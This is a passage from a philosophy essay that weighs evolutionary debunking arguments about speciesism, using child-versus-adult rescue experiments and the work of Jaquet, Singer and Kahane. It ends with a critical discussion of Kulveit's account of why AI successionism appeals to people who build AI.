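In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) gave 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults versions of a problem in which two boats are sinking, nobody on board can swim, and only one boat can be saved. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide.

| Who is in the boats | Children: save human | Children: save animal | Adults: save human | Adults: save animal |
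|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| One human, one pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |

With a hundred dogs in the second boat, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults still saved the one human. (The abstract's "almost all adults" is an exaggeration.) The children weren't just choosing the larger number, because the pattern remained after the researchers left out those who seemed to do that, such as children who had saved ten plates and let a person drown. The children also didn't think much more highly of the animals' minds than the adults did, since both groups gave similar ratings for how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel.

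The children may have been saying what they would like rather than what they thought was right, so Wilks and colleagues asked 61 other children and 64 adults which boat Mr X, who always does the right thing, would save. This time the children leaned slightly towards humans over dogs, but still much less than the adults did.

To separate species from intelligence, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told participants a story in which a magical snowfall had made some humans and monkeys much cleverer and others less clever. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then chose whether to save a person or a monkey from drowning. Their average answers can be read on a scale from 1, if everyone saved the person, to −1, if everyone saved the monkey. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, the average was 0.62 for American adults and 0.14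 for American children. In Spain the figures were 0.60 and 0.18. So the adults gave more weight to species itself than the children did.

The adults' preference had limits, though. When Spanish adults had to choose between one clever person and five equally clever monkeys, they leaned slightly towards the monkeys. Their choices didn't differ significantly from the children's in any case that set one person against five monkeys.

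These results raise a problem for Jaquet's second step. He says that tribalism appears very early, and cites experiments in which three-year-old white Americans already preferred white faces. If the same tendency made people favour humans, we would expect that preference to be strong in childhood too. Wilks and colleagues suggest instead that a weak preference may come early, and that people learn the stronger adult preference from their society, probably in adolescence. Jaquet could answer that evolution made us ready to take sides and society teaches us which sides there are, much as children learn which football team their family supports. That answer is reasonable, but it means evolution explains much less about why humanity is the group people favour.

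It would be a mistake to treat the children's answers as what people think before society corrupts them. Children who were regularly around dogs leaned towards saving dogs over humans in the first boat study, while the other children leaned towards humans. This looks like partiality with the dog counted as one of the family. (The second study, which was much smaller, found no significant difference.)

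Learning something late also doesn't make it false, as long division shows. Whether the preference for humans is discredited depends on how people come to hold it more strongly. They might do so because they eat meat and would rather not feel guilty, or because they come to understand what a person loses by dying young and what her death does to everyone who relied on her. The boat studies can't distinguish these explanations, because they compared children with adults and didn't follow anyone through adolescence. Among the children, the older ones didn't favour humans significantly more than the younger ones did.

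### Whether tribalism tracks the truth

Jaquet gives two arguments for his third step. The first is that evolution favoured tribalism because it helped our ancestors reproduce, so any true moral beliefs it produced would be true by luck. He compares them with the predictions of Paul, an octopus famous for picking winners at the 2010 World Cup. The second is that tribalism has a terrible record. It helps to explain why people believe that other races matter less, and why employers send 50% more interview invitations to applicants with white-sounding names than to equally qualified applicants with black-sounding ones.

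Anyone can confirm the employers' mistake by comparing the CVs, but moral mistakes are harder to establish. MacIntyre's patriot thinks she owes more to her compatriots than to foreigners, and would say that her tribal feelings have led her to a truth. Jaquet can't cite her belief as another error without assuming that she is wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that racism is wrong, but the patriot can say that racism is loyalty to the wrong group.

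Most people also believe they owe more to their friends and children than to strangers. Jaquet replies that those beliefs probably come from evolved mechanisms other than tribalism, which works among people who don't know one another. He adds that they may be unjustified too. If so, a mother's belief that she should feed her own baby first is no better justified than the belief that humans matter more. Many people would sooner doubt that evolution discredits beliefs than doubt that the mother should feed her own baby first.

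The random groups in Tajfel's experiment give Jaquet a better argument, which doesn't depend on evolution or on counting errors. If people favour their own side even when a random draw has just created it, the feeling that someone is "one of us" is no evidence that the group deserves their loyalty, even if it sometimes does.

How much this matters depends on how much of the intuition comes from tribalism. Jaquet has argued elsewhere that part of it comes from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. Most people who eat meat don't want to harm animals, and they can ease the discomfort by deciding that animals don't matter much. He suggests subtracting both influences from a person's confidence. If someone is 90% sure that humans matter more, and tribalism has added 30 points and dissonance 25, she should be only 35% sure:

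90 − (30 + 25) = 35

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If each influence added 10 points, she could still be 70% sure. If dissonance works partly by making people more tribal, subtracting both effects would count some points twice. A full calculation would also have to add back any points she had lost for irrational reasons, such as affection for a childhood dog.

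### Whether concern for everyone has better origins

In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend impartial concern against this kind of argument. Sidgwick held that everyone's good matters equally, but he also thought it reasonable for a person to put her own good first, and he never found a way to choose between the two. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to choose the first. Natural selection easily explains why people think it reasonable to favour themselves and their families, whether or not it is reasonable. It doesn't explain why anyone would think a distant stranger's good matters as much as her own, since ancestors who acted on that belief would have left fewer descendants.

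They infer that people reached the impartial principle by reasoning. Our ancestors needed reason to survive, and creatures that can reason will discover some truths that don't help them survive, such as those of higher mathematics. Jaquet makes a similar point, using an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Seeing the stars did little to help our ancestors survive, but the eyes that let them see things on Earth also let them see the stars.

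Universal concern could also be an evolutionary accident. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has replaced her own young, because whatever gapes in her nest is usually her own chick. People who evolved to care for children and companions might likewise care about strangers because nothing limits the feeling to those it evolved for. So a belief can come from a process that has nothing to do with moral truth even if it didn't help our ancestors reproduce.

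Kahane raises a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Besides the principle that everyone's good matters equally, utilitarians need a view of what is good for anyone. They usually say that pleasure is good and suffering is bad, but evolution explains those beliefs at least as easily as it explains favouring one's family, since animals that didn't mind injury soon died. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, utilitarians have to give up the belief that suffering is bad, and would then have no reason to relieve it. If they can keep that belief despite its origin, people who believe in favouring their own may be able to keep theirs.

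Singer could reply, as Nagel might, that how pain feels is enough to show that it is bad, whatever part evolution played in that belief. This is a good reply about pain, and there may be no close equivalent for loyalty to one's species. But in giving it, Singer would accept that a belief can have an evolutionary explanation and still be justified, so a critic of partiality has to show that partial people have no reason for their loyalties beyond the feelings evolution gave them. A father who says that his daughter depends on him is giving such a reason, and it isn't a bad one just because evolution helped make him love her.

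The sense that the universe must be for something also has a suspect origin. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), the psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that young children like to explain even rocks by their purpose. They might say that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves. Someone who simply feels that there must be a cosmic purpose should probably trust the feeling less after learning this. But the finding doesn't affect Goff's argument from the constants of physics, which has to be judged on the physics.

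### Why people might welcome a successor

Dissonance may also help to explain successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) points out that most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they go on building it and want to think of themselves as good people. It is also sad to imagine machines outdoing humans at everything, and frightening to imagine extinction. An idea that relieves these feelings has a good chance of spreading, and successionism does so by presenting machines as our rightful heirs, their builders as heroes with history on their side, and the future as wonderful.

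Kulveit thinks that people build such ideas from attitudes that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty, the belief that progress is inevitable, or the thought that AIs are our children. They can also borrow the language of campaigns against racism and speciesism, so that defending humanity sounds like bigotry. Page's remark to Musk would fit this description.

Kulveit says he is explaining why these ideas may spread "irrespective of their truth value". He believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately. He is right to keep the explanation apart from those arguments. Shiller's case for replacement has premises that anyone can examine, and knowing why an engineer might find the conclusion comforting doesn't show which premise is false.

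Kulveit's explanation also has much less evidence behind it than the one about meat. Caviola and colleagues cite experiments in which people who expected to eat meat soon were more likely to play down what animals can think and feel. Kulveit offers no comparable evidence about people who build AI. One reader objects that most successionists never felt the fear or sadness, because they have always assumed that progress is good. Kulveit acknowledges that an uneasy engineer can also comfort herself in other ways, by deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. A similar faith also existed before anyone worked in AI, since C. S. Lewis was making fun of it in the 1940s.

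Another reader says one could write much the same post about the movement to make AI safe. People who believe they are saving the world from AI also get to be heroes. Someone who appears to be Kulveit replies that he has somewhat overlapping worries about ideas of AI doom. If everyone in the argument has a flattering reason for their view, pointing this out can't settle who is right, but it can still help people check themselves. For example, an engineer who first finds Shiller's argument convincing in the week she accepts a job at an AI company has good reason to reread it.

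### Preferences and relationships

Debunking arguments apply to beliefs, not preferences. A woman who learns that she loves sweet food because sugar was scarce for her ancestors hasn't discovered a mistake. For the same reason, debunking arguments don't discredit Musk's claim to be simply pro-human, or the appeal some opponents of successionism make to an inborn preference for one's own kind.

Learning where a preference comes from can still change it. An employer who learns she has been favouring applicants with white-sounding names will usually want to stop, because she can't approve of the habit. A father who reads about the evolution of parental love will go on loving his daughter, because he can still approve of his love when he knows its cause. People who prefer humans need to ask which case theirs is more like. They also need more than a preference to justify acting on it in ways that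 harm others. Anyone who says it is permissible to let a pig suffer for bacon is making a moral claim, and that claim could have discreditable origins.

Someone who appeals to a relationship also claims that being human together gives people a reason to help one another. Many people seem to think this way about species. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked 394 American adults to imagine a rescuer who can take food either to trapped chimpanzees or to trapped humans with similar mental abilities. If the rescuer was human, 79% said it should feed the humans, and if the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees. The majority favored the rescuer's own species in each case, although the gap between the figures suggests that some people also think humans are worth more.

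Jaquet's argument can still apply to the relationship, because people can be speciesists without thinking that humans are worth more. Tribalism could also lead people to believe that every group should look after its own members, since that belief lets them favour their side without feeling guilty.

But people can be loyal to their own side without caring whether others are loyal to theirs, so it helps to ask them about groups they don't belong to. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues described two alien species, the Atlans and the Bredlans, with minds as advanced as ours. When an Atlan could save either an Atlan or a Bredlan, 45% of participants said it should save the Atlan, and 48% said it should toss a coin. When a human had to choose between the same two aliens, 95% said to toss a coin. Participants who told the Atlan to save its own kind can't have been favouring their own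 species, though they may have been picturing the Atlans as people like themselves.
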